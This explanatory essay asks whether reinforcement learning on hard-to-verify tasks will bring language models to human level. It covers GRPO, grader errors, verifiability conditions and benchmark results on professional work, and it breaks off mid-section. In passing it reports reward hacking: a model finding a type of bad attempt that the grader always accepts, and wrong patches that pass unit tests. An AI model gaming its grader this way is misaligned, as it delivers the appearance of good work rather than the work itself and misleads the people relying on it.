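# Will reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks bring language models to human level at every task?

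## The forecast and the training method behind it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to predict text, one word or piece of a word at a time. People use LLMs to answer questions, write software and do office work. Developers now improve these models largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. RL has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. One forecast is that extending RL to tasks that no program can reliably check will soon bring language models to human level at every task.

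Many people who build the models believe something close to this. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the laboratories as betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated settings will lead to general intelligence, though he has doubts. Scale AI's talk *New Frontier of AI*, given at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, presented RL beyond easily verifiable domains as the way to close the remaining gaps. Scale AI sells training data to the laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

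### How a model practises

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads text, predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes more about its methods than most of its rivals, pretrained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, so it can produce a plausible attempt at almost anything a person might write, but there is no particular reason for the attempt to be right.

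RL comes next. Suppose the task is a competition math problem with a known numerical answer. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A grader gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final number matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then changes the weights to make solutions like the successful ones more likely and solutions like the failed ones less likely. This process repeats with new problems for thousands of rounds.

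The algorithm still has to decide how hard to push on each attempt. A raw reward is a poor guide, since a pass on a problem that the model always passes contains no news. An older algorithm, PPO, dealt with this by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict what reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the second model and compared each attempt with its siblings. They named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its core is one line:

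advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage is the size and direction of the push. Take the eight solutions and let two of them pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73. Each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two strong pushes up and the six weak pushes down add to zero. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

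| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

So rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect on the update. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so if a solution takes a needless detour but still reaches the right answer, the detour is reinforced too. Only averaging over many attempts separates the useful steps from the useless ones. Two further terms keep the update small. A clip limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

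The top row of the table, where all eight attempts fail, matters most for the forecast. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight pass, but then there was less to learn. How often all attempts fail depends on how good the model already is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all K attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates this as about 18.5% for p = 0.1 and 16 attempts. At p = 0.01 it rises to 85%, and if p is exactly zero, every attempt fails no matter how many the model makes.

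This causes practical problems for anyone who trains a model on hard tasks. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses the name "dead zone" for problems that a model almost never solves. On the paper's hard set, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems even with 16 tries at each. The paper's remedy is to give the model the start of a written solution and let it finish, which requires that someone has already written one. *DAPO* (2025) discards every problem on which all attempts get the same score and samples others until the batch is full. That avoids wasted updates, but it doesn't teach the model to solve the problems in the dead zone. People who build training tasks try to avoid such problems from the start. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, heard from several that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one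 success in 64 or 128 attempts.

It also explains why pretraining has to come first. A model with random weights would fail every attempt in every group and never improve. DeepSeek's researchers credit the large amount of mathematics and code in their pretraining text with giving the model plausible solutions, from which RL can pick out the good ones.

The GRPO formula doesn't require rewards to measure correctness. It compares numerical scores, which can come from a program, a person or another model. Shao and colleagues used rewards from a second model even for mathematics. RL therefore already works on essays and business plans in the narrow sense that it can turn eight scores into eight advantages. But the formula also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which can magnify small differences. If a grader scores eight essays on a ten-point scale and gives seven of them 7.0 and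 one 7.1, the higher-scoring essay gets an advantage of +2.65 and the rest get −0.38, the same as if one proof had been right and seven wrong. Some later versions of the formula, including the one in *Max Out GRPO Signal*, leave out the division.

### From human ratings to checked answers

The first widely used form of RL on language models was RL from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the language model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. DeepSeek's researchers trace the idea to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and its familiar form to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. RLHF made chatbots pleasant to use, but it was less clear that it made them better at solving problems. In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a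 vibe check" (quoted in Willison 2024). He added that nobody had yet convincingly shown real RL on a language model in an open domain and at scale, because it is so hard to find an objective reward there.

About a month later OpenAI introduced o1, the first of what people now call reasoning models. It writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI trained it with RL on mathematics and coding problems that had checkable answers. That November, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its usual name, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. It kept the RLHF set-up but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Half of the about 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics, and the other half were instructions with a constraint that a program could test. The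 gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on a set of grade-school problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on a harder set.

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported results for R1-Zero, a model its researchers trained by running GRPO directly on a pretrained model, without any human demonstrations. The model made 16 attempts at each question and was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches without having been shown how.

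Each of those steps used 512 attempts, or about 5.3 million in all. A person spending a minute on each would have needed about 44 working years to mark them. The main attraction of grading by program is that no person has to mark the attempts, so the amount of practice depends on computing power, which the laboratories can buy.

Since then the laboratories have applied RL to other kinds of work. Barber and Denain report that "enterprise workflows" are a major area of growth, with tasks such as filing an expense report, building a pivot table, or updating customer records in a copy of a company's software. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, Kantrowitz (2026) cites a Scale AI manager as saying that RL made up over half of the firm's training work in February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. This is one vendor's account of its own business,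 but it fits what Barber and Denain heard.

Based on their work on R1, DeepSeek's researchers expected machines trained this way to surpass people at any task that a verifier can effectively evaluate, however hard the task is for humans. For tasks such as writing, where they knew of no reliable reward, they called scaling up pure RL an open challenge. They did use reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage. The forecast goes further, so it needs a reason to think that the open challenge will be solved.

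### Two questions and six premises

In April 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, posed two questions that still frame the issue well. She wrote *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* for readers outside the field. Her first question was where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems. Her second was how far skill gained in the graded areas carries over to everything else. She summarized these as what developers can do at massive scale and what they don't need to do at that scale.

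She thought AI would keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of the two went quite well. If grading spreads, developers can repeat the R1 recipe in many more fields. If skill spills over, they can keep training models in the fields they have already mastered, and the models will improve in the others too. She also noticed that intuitions about both questions differ sharply by profession. Many machine-learning researchers expect some mixture of the two to produce systems that are extremely intelligent in all fields. Less technical people tend to be far more sceptical, often, she thought, because they don't know how much grading and spillover already exists.

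Her own guess was also a mixture. She expected automatic grading to reach some further fields, though only a small share of what people want from AI. She also expected enough spillover for a small, hand-made set of examples to then cover a much wider range of work. "Small" could still mean hundreds or thousands of examples per field, and she left open how broad a field might be. The job is manageable if one set can cover "be a personal assistant", but very long if booking flights and scheduling meetings each need their own.

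Toner asked about the next couple of years of progress. Human level at every task is a much stronger claim, and an argument for it needs more parts:

1. The gaps in what models can do come mainly from missing training. Models are weak at certain tasks because nobody has given them enough practice there, and practice would fix it.
2. Hard-to-verify work can be graded. People, other models or lists of written criteria can score a legal brief or a lesson plan well enough to train on.
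3. Higher grades mean better work, and they go on meaning it after long training aimed at the grade.
4. Where grading fails, skill transfers. A model that has learned to plan, check itself and recover from mistakes on graded tasks will do the same on tasks that nobody can grade.
5. Enough practice is available. Developers can build or find settings that resemble the real work closely and that a model can attempt a great many times.
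6. All this reaches every task, and soon.

Premises 2 and 4 restate Toner's two questions as assertions, and the forecast needs only one of them to hold for any given task. If nobody ever finds a good way to score a negotiation, models could still reach human level at negotiating if skill carries over from work that a grader can score. If skill hardly carries over at all, developers must build tasks and graders one field at a time, which is slow and expensive but might eventually work. The forecast would be wrong if graders couldn't score some task and skill from other work didn't carry over to it.

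The remaining premises have no such substitutes. If some gaps come from the way the models are built, and practice doesn't remove them, then neither route closes them. Premise 3 belongs to the grading route, and without it a model can reach a perfect score without becoming more useful. The amount of practice required in premise 5 depends on transfer, because the further skill spreads from each trained task, the fewer tasks a developer has to build. Disputes about the supply of practice are therefore often disputes about transfer. Premise 6 contains two claims, one about scope and one about time, so a person could accept the whole argument as a description of where RL ends up and still think that "soon" is wrong by decades.

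## What makes a task hard to verify

A task is verifiable to the extent that some available grader gives good attempts higher scores than bad ones, cheaply, quickly and for as many attempts as training requires. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and a task becomes more verifiable when someone builds a better grader, even if the task stays the same.

Automatic checkers make mistakes even on the standard examples of easy-to-verify tasks. If the answer to a math problem is 1/2 and a model writes 0.5, a program that only compares the two strings will mark it wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, cites an audit in which four set-ups of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

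### Wei's five conditions and Karpathy's three

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He broke verifiability down into five conditions:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: a grader can check a solution in a few seconds.
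3. Scale: a grader can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size meets all five criteria. A program can immediately check whether the pieces fit, and the smaller the outer hexagon, the better the solution. Google's AlphaEvolve system works on problems like this by guessing and checking on a huge scale. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

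"Law" is a strong word for this, since nobody has measured the proportion. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But he also points out that hard-to-verify benchmarks would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with. The benchmarks show that AI gets good at tasks that are easy to check, but not how much more slowly it improves at other tasks.

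Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) sets three conditions for the environment in which a model practises. It must be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. "Efficient" roughly covers Wei's speed and scale. Wei's conditions don't include resettability, which matters for tasks in the real world, where a negotiator can't go back to the morning before the meeting. Karpathy doesn't require the score to measure anything worthwhile. One of his examples of a verifiable goal is the amount of time people spend watching videos. A program can count the minutes exactly, but a person may regret the hour they spent watching. Wei's low-noise condition addresses this problem, provided that "quality" means the quality people care about.

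### A definite answer is not the same as an easy check

When the first reasoning models came out, Toner often heard that they work well on questions with a clearly right or wrong answer. She thought this mixed up two things. Whether a certain chemical reaction can produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it out takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that has to satisfy a fixed set of constraints has no single right answer, since countless poems would do, but checking whether a given poem satisfies them is easy. RL could therefore train a model to write such poems far more readily than to design reactions. (Whether the poems would be any good is another question, which the constraints don't touch.)

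Objectivity is also separate from speed of feedback. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Whether it would make the general population healthier is an objective question, but answering it would take years. Feedback can also be quick but subjective. A comedian knows within seconds whether a joke got a laugh, but people in the same room disagree about whether it was funny, and the next day's audience may not laugh at it.

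RL can use any scores that favour better attempts, so it doesn't need a task to have one correct answer. To show that RL can't work for legal arguments or novels, which have no single correct version, critics would have to show that no grader can tell better ones from worse at an affordable price.

Sometimes a developer can prepare the check in advance. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a math problem and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with self-contained tests, from problems that a grader can check only with privileged information, such as competition problems with known answers. A great deal of RL on mathematics relies on privileged information. It also helps with grading longer answers. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that language models grade competition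 proofs substantially better when they have a set of reference solutions. But a grader has no answer key for a problem that nobody has solved yet.

### The gap between generating and verifying

Toner calls herself a terrible designer, but she can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Managers often judge work they couldn't have done themselves. If language models have the same ability, a model can grade work that is better than its own, and those grades can train a better model. The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges work and how well it produces it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) defines the gap for a pair of models, one that produces attempts and one that scores them. Roughly, it is how much average quality rises when attempts are weighted according to their scores. If the gap is zero, the scores can't improve the model.

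Puzzles don't show that checking is always easier than doing, though people often cite them as evidence. A sudoku takes a while to solve and almost no time to check. Computer scientists believe, though they haven't proved, that a large class of problems is like this, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trace one kind of gap between doing and checking, which they call computational, to this belief. But the class includes, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has shown that writing a business plan or a novel belongs to it, so we can't infer that either is easier to check than to write.

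Davidson and colleagues distinguish the computational gap from an aesthetic one, like Toner's with logos, and a factual one, which they measured. They trained eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease. During training, the models learned to confirm the right answer before they could supply it, although in most models this gap closed as training went on. The researchers then rewrote the sentences with a new answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure but accepted both the new answer and the old one when asked to verify, so they were now better at supplying the answer than at verifying it.

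Checking work can also be harder than producing it outside the laboratory. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. A plausible made-up statistic that takes one sentence to write may take an afternoon to refute. This makes it harder to train language models on essays, since they are very good at writing plausible sentences. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found evidence of a more general problem, that models can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand it. The models it tested are now very old, but a similar problem has appeared in mathematics. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes models as approaching gold-medal performance on some competition problems, while reliably grading university-level proofs remains an open challenge.

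AI safety researchers disagree about how often checking a solution is easier than finding one. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces most of its author's differences with Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, to this question. The author's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to check.

### Six tasks

A program with unit tests comes close to the ideal. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, which takes moments, and the share of tests passed gives a continuous score. Unit tests are weakest on the low-noise condition, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests for one well-known set of problems 80-fold, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. In another study, an automated attacker looked for patches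 that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs.

A mathematical proof in ordinary language is also either valid or not, so it meets the condition of objective truth, at least for a pass/fail grade. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For proofs in ordinary language, low noise is again the weak condition, even when experts do the grading. In *GTBench* (2026), which covers graduate-level graph theory, one pair of experts reached a kappa of only 0.52 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement comes from partial credit. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found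 that graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants agreed with each other on 87 to 95% of grades, but with a language model on only 63 to 82%. The model often found real mistakes but deducted too many points for them, or marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip.

Better automatic graders exist. The one in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) gave 14 models average grades that correlated with those of human experts at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends human checks on individual results. This matters for RL, which rewards individual proofs, because a grader can rank 14 models correctly and still misjudge many of their proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested 20 frontier models as graders and found that they fell short of expert-level agreement. Cost is less of an obstacle. According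 to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the best cheap models match frontier ones on pass/fail grades at 1 to 10% of the price.

Some parts of a legal memo are easier to verify than others. A program can check that the cited cases exist and that the quotations match, but judging whether the analysis is sound takes an expert. Two good lawyers may disagree about it, so the memo only partly meets the criterion of objective truth. It is also slow to verify, since a careful reader has to look up the cases. A court might eventually settle the question, but most memos are never tested in court, and a ruling depends on much besides the memo.

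The most obvious difficulty in verifying the quality of a novel is that there is no objectively correct answer, and even careful readers disagree. A developer could address this by deciding whose taste counts, perhaps that of a panel of editors. The task would then have a standard, but the editors would need many hours to judge each novel. A model could read the book far faster and judge it in their place, but the accuracy of its verdicts would depend on how well it predicts what the editors would have thought.

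By contrast, the business plan has a very objective standard, since an accountant can measure profit. But the result takes years to arrive, and nobody can restart the same company in the same market with a different plan, so the task fails on speed and on Karpathy's criterion of resettability. Profit is also a noisy measure, because a good plan can lose money when a competitor gets lucky. A grader can score the written plan in seconds, but that score measures how convincing the plan looks.

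Choosing a research question fully meets none of Wei's conditions. Scientists disagree about which questions are important. Results may take a decade and depend on who does the work, and a good question can lead to a negative result. Ranking several questions is especially hard because the researcher pursues one and never finds out what the others would have yielded.

These failures need different remedies. More tests will make a program's grade less noisy, and a panel can settle whose taste in novels counts, but neither makes a company's results arrive sooner.

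### Verifiability depends on the model's skill

The share of rewarded attempts that are good depends on how often the model succeeds, as well as on the grader. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones, and a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, the grader rewards about 47 of the 50 good attempts and 95 of the 950 bad ones, so only a third of the rewarded attempts are good. If the model succeeds half the time on the same task, the same grader rewards 475 good attempts and 50 bad ones, so about 90% of the rewarded attempts are good.

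The model can still learn the right thing in the first case, because any given good attempt is far more likely to earn a reward than any given bad one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed a simplified version of GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and found that the direction of learning depends only on the difference between the acceptance rates for good and bad attempts, here 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. If the difference is positive, the model improves; if it is zero, the model drifts; and if it is negative, the model gets worse. They confirmed the turning point at zero by training a small model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards.

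Speed is another matter. Putting the example into their formula gives the last column of this table:

| Model's success rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are good | Speed of learning, relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 27% |
| 5% | 33% | 53% |
| 20% | 70% | 77% |
| 50% | 90% | 85% |

The same errors therefore slow a weak model's learning much more than a strong one's. By the formula, a model with a 5% success rate learns about 12 times more slowly than one with a 50% success rate even when the grader is perfect, and about 19 times more slowly with the noisy grader. In theory, longer training makes up for this, but real training runs are limited. Gupta and Joshi note that when Rad and colleagues corrupted the rewards until the difference was only 0.3, the model finished at 14.6 to 16.0 points, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. False acceptances did more damage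 than false rejections. All of this assumes that the grader's mistakes are random. If the grader always accepts a certain type of bad attempt, a model that discovers this type will learn to produce it.

A task can look unverifiable just because current models are bad at it. For example, a model might be asked to reproduce a published experiment and graded with a checklist of everything a correct version must do. If every attempt is hopeless, they all score roughly zero, and the task seems to provide no training signal. Once models get some of the parts right, the same checklist begins to separate better attempts from worse ones.

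This argument is good for tasks with a known target, but it is much weaker for choosing a research question. Nobody has a checklist for making that choice, and better attempts won't produce one.

Rising skill can also make a task harder to verify. The example kept the grader's false acceptance rate at 10%, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that the rate varies in practice. They had 15 models grade one another's answers without a reference answer. As a grader, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions written by a weak model but only 17% of those written by a strong one. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason from it quite consistently. A grader that accepts 83% of bad attempts is nearly useless. If a model succeeded half the time, only 55% of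 its rewarded attempts would be good, even if the grader accepted every good one.

Graders also had more trouble recognising correct answers to hard problems, often because they solved the problem themselves, got it wrong, and marked the correct answer down because it differed from theirs. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at grading, but on hard math problems their grading accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. These models were from 2024 and 2025. Current models surely do better on the same problems, but they also make subtler mistakes. Whether a task becomes easier or harder to verify over time depends on whether graders improve as fast as the models they grade.

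### Is any task unverifiable in principle?

Andrej Karpathy told an audience in April 2026 that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent" (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). For writing, he suggested using a council of language models as judges, which he thought would probably give something reasonable. Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) predicts that people will soon publish documents with a machine-checked list of properties, such as accurate facts, consistent logic, a novel central idea and readable prose. Splitting quality into parts like this makes it easier to check, though a blog post could pass all four checks and still not be worth reading. A general solution has been slower to arrive. In April 2026, The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported that nothing concrete had yet come of the previous summer's rumours of a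 "universal verifier" from OpenAI.

Karpathy is probably right on the narrow question. If nobody could tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one, even with unlimited time and evidence, it would be meaningless to call a person good at it or a model human-level. The forecast can therefore ignore such tasks. The closest real cases are choices whose alternatives nobody ever observes, such as which research question to pursue. No one can verify a single choice of that kind. Someone could verify which kinds of choices tend to lead to good results by following thousands of researchers for decades, but that is far too slow and noisy to train on.

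A task can become harder to verify as the standard of work rises. Almost any grader with a little knowledge of law can tell a competent legal memo from an incompetent one. To reach the level of the best lawyers, a model needs a grader that can tell an excellent memo from a competent one, which is much harder to build. Without such a grader, RL will take the model only as far as competence. After that, every attempt gets about the same score, and the training algorithm has only noise in the scores to learn from.

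## What "human level at every task" means, where models fall short, and why

A model that writes competent legal memos but never excellent ones is worse than the best lawyers and may well be better than the average one. Whether it has reached human level depends on which humans we compare it to. The forecast also does not specify which tasks count, or whether a model that does most parts of a job well can do the job.

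### Choosing the target

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes two baselines for comparing a model with people: the typical adult and the expert. These baselines differ greatly for professional work. Most adults have never written a legal memo, so a model can write one better than the typical adult and still be useless to a law firm. The choice of baseline hardly matters for everyday skills, such as telling whether two lines on a page cross, because almost everyone is an expert at them.

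If "human level" meant expertise at every task, no person would reach it, since a good tax lawyer usually can't animate an advertisement. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore compare models with groups of people. For a forecast about models doing people's work, a sensible standard is someone who does the task competently for a living. That standard is higher than the typical adult and lower than the best in the field.

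The forecast is about language models, so the natural reading excludes physical labour. Toner pointed out in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, that this is already a very large exclusion and that the line between physical and cognitive work is hard to draw. An event planner can do most of the job on a computer, but will do it worse without walking through the venue. Toner's husband, a chemist, once worked with a senior scientist who could in theory have advised him by video call, so the advice would usually count as a cognitive task. But the scientist had spent 40 or 50 years in laboratories, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI system with no hands-on experience doing as well.

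People also disagree about whether to judge a model by its best work or its worst. Coey (2026) observes in *On Jaggedness* that people who look at the best work see fast progress, while those who look at the worst see slow progress, because every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. The right standard depends on how the model is used. A mathematician who needs one correct proof can discard a hundred failed attempts, but a chatbot that talks to millions of people can do lasting harm in one terrible conversation.

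In a job with many steps, one weak step can ruin the result even if the model is excellent on average. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all go right, and a model does 19 of them with 99% reliability and the other with 50%. The average step succeeds about 97% of the time, but the job succeeds only 0.99^19 × 0.5 ≈ 41% of the time.

| Reliability of the 20 steps | Average step | Whole job |
|---|---|---|
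| 19 at 99%, one at 50% | 96.6% | 41% |
| All 20 at 96.6% | 96.6% | 50% |
| 19 at 100%, one at 50% | 97.5% | 50% |
| All 20 at 99% | 99% | 82% |

Bringing the weak step up to the level of the others doubles the success rate, while making the 19 strong steps perfect raises it by only nine percentage points. A model that is equally reliable at every step does better than an uneven one with the same average.

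The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs a failure. If the model notices when the weak step has gone wrong and gets one more try, that step succeeds 75% of the time and the whole job succeeds 62% of the time. If a developer instead gives the weak step to a person who is 99% reliable at it, the job succeeds 82% of the time. Coey therefore expects large economic gains well before models reach human level at their worst tasks, provided that people can split the work up cheaply, though some jobs are too messy for that.

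A job also involves more than the tasks someone has written down. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick describes a project in which GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are very thorough syntheses of medical research. The project took two days, compared with about 12 working years by the usual methods, and the model was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These failures made up less than 1% of the errors, and a person still had to deal with them. Giving the model an email account would probably have fixed more of them than any amount of training.

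### Where models stand on open-ended work

The broadest comparison with professionals is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and a task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client from a price list. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. They could sometimes guess, for example because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each comparison took over an hour.

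In the original results, from autumn 2025, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score of 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Two equally good professionals who tied 14% of the time would each score 57% on this measure, so the model was already past parity on these tasks.

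Newer models have attempted the same tasks, but without a human comparison it is hard to say how much progress they have made. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis has a model compare pairs of outputs from other models, and Brand and Burnham note that this version includes no human work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. This is a gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show how often an expert would prefer Astra's work to a professional's.

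A model can also score above parity on average and still produce some very bad work. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts examine the tasks GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. However, 23% of the ratings favoured the model. In the main comparison, two human experts agreed only 71% of the time, so some of the losses and wins depended on who was judging.

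*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. The best system completed 2.5% of 240 real projects, which came mostly from freelancers and included animated videos, architectural plans, product designs and games. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. The model gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy them and still fall below professional standards. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, though high agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the work fails.

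That was in October 2025. In the newest results, from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance jobs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. These results date from around the middle of 2026, based on The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which places them about eight months after the index first came out. Stronger models have come out since, so the current figure is probably higher.

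Some of the increase came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had a limit of one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The extra time and software don't explain most of the rise, because Opus 4.5 already had more of both than the first systems and scored only about 4%. The Center for AI Safety also displays three sample projects by Fable 5 and judges that a client wouldn't accept any of them as finished work.

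By contrast, models have beaten experienced professionals at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI with ordinary people, elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had each had a median of around 10,000 career conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5). The study also measured donations, which the canvassers increased by 6.6 points over a control group, while the confidence interval for the AI's increase was 16.6 to 26.0 points. All the conversations were in text, which suits a language model but prevents canvassers from using their voice and facial expressions, so the result doesn't show that AI would be more persuasive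 than canvassers in person.

Research has gone less well. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a test in which agents took on the central questions of two good unpublished papers, and each paper's authors graded the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. Two papers is a tiny sample, and authors who have already answered a question their own way may undervalue a different approach. Still, a failure to make substantial progress is more than a disagreement about style, and the authors know the question better than a random reviewer would.

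No program can reliably grade any of this work, yet the results range from beating professionals to failing most of the time. Current models can therefore do well on some hard-to-verify tasks, and they still fail many tasks that are easy to verify. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* consists of 122 long professional tasks whose outcomes can be verified. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. Gemini's average score is much higher, at 77.4%. If that score gives credit for partly finished tasks, as it appears to, the model gets most of the work right but still fails more than half of the tasks, as in the 20-step problem.

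Task length doesn't consistently predict the results either. In the original GDPval results, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as the human working time rises. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Yet they can do some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. GDPval's tasks are self-contained and mostly involve research and writing. The freelance projects usually require the model to make something that looks or sounds right, and the research papers required it to work out what was worth trying.

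### How much of this is missing training?

Toner's first explanation for jaggedness, the unevenness of models' skills, is that some tasks are harder to verify than others. This fits premise 1, that the gaps come mainly from missing training. Her most everyday example of a task that is hard to verify is arranging summer camps for several children, whose friends are going to different camps with different dates and reviews. The task isn't intellectually demanding, but setting up a reward for it is hard.

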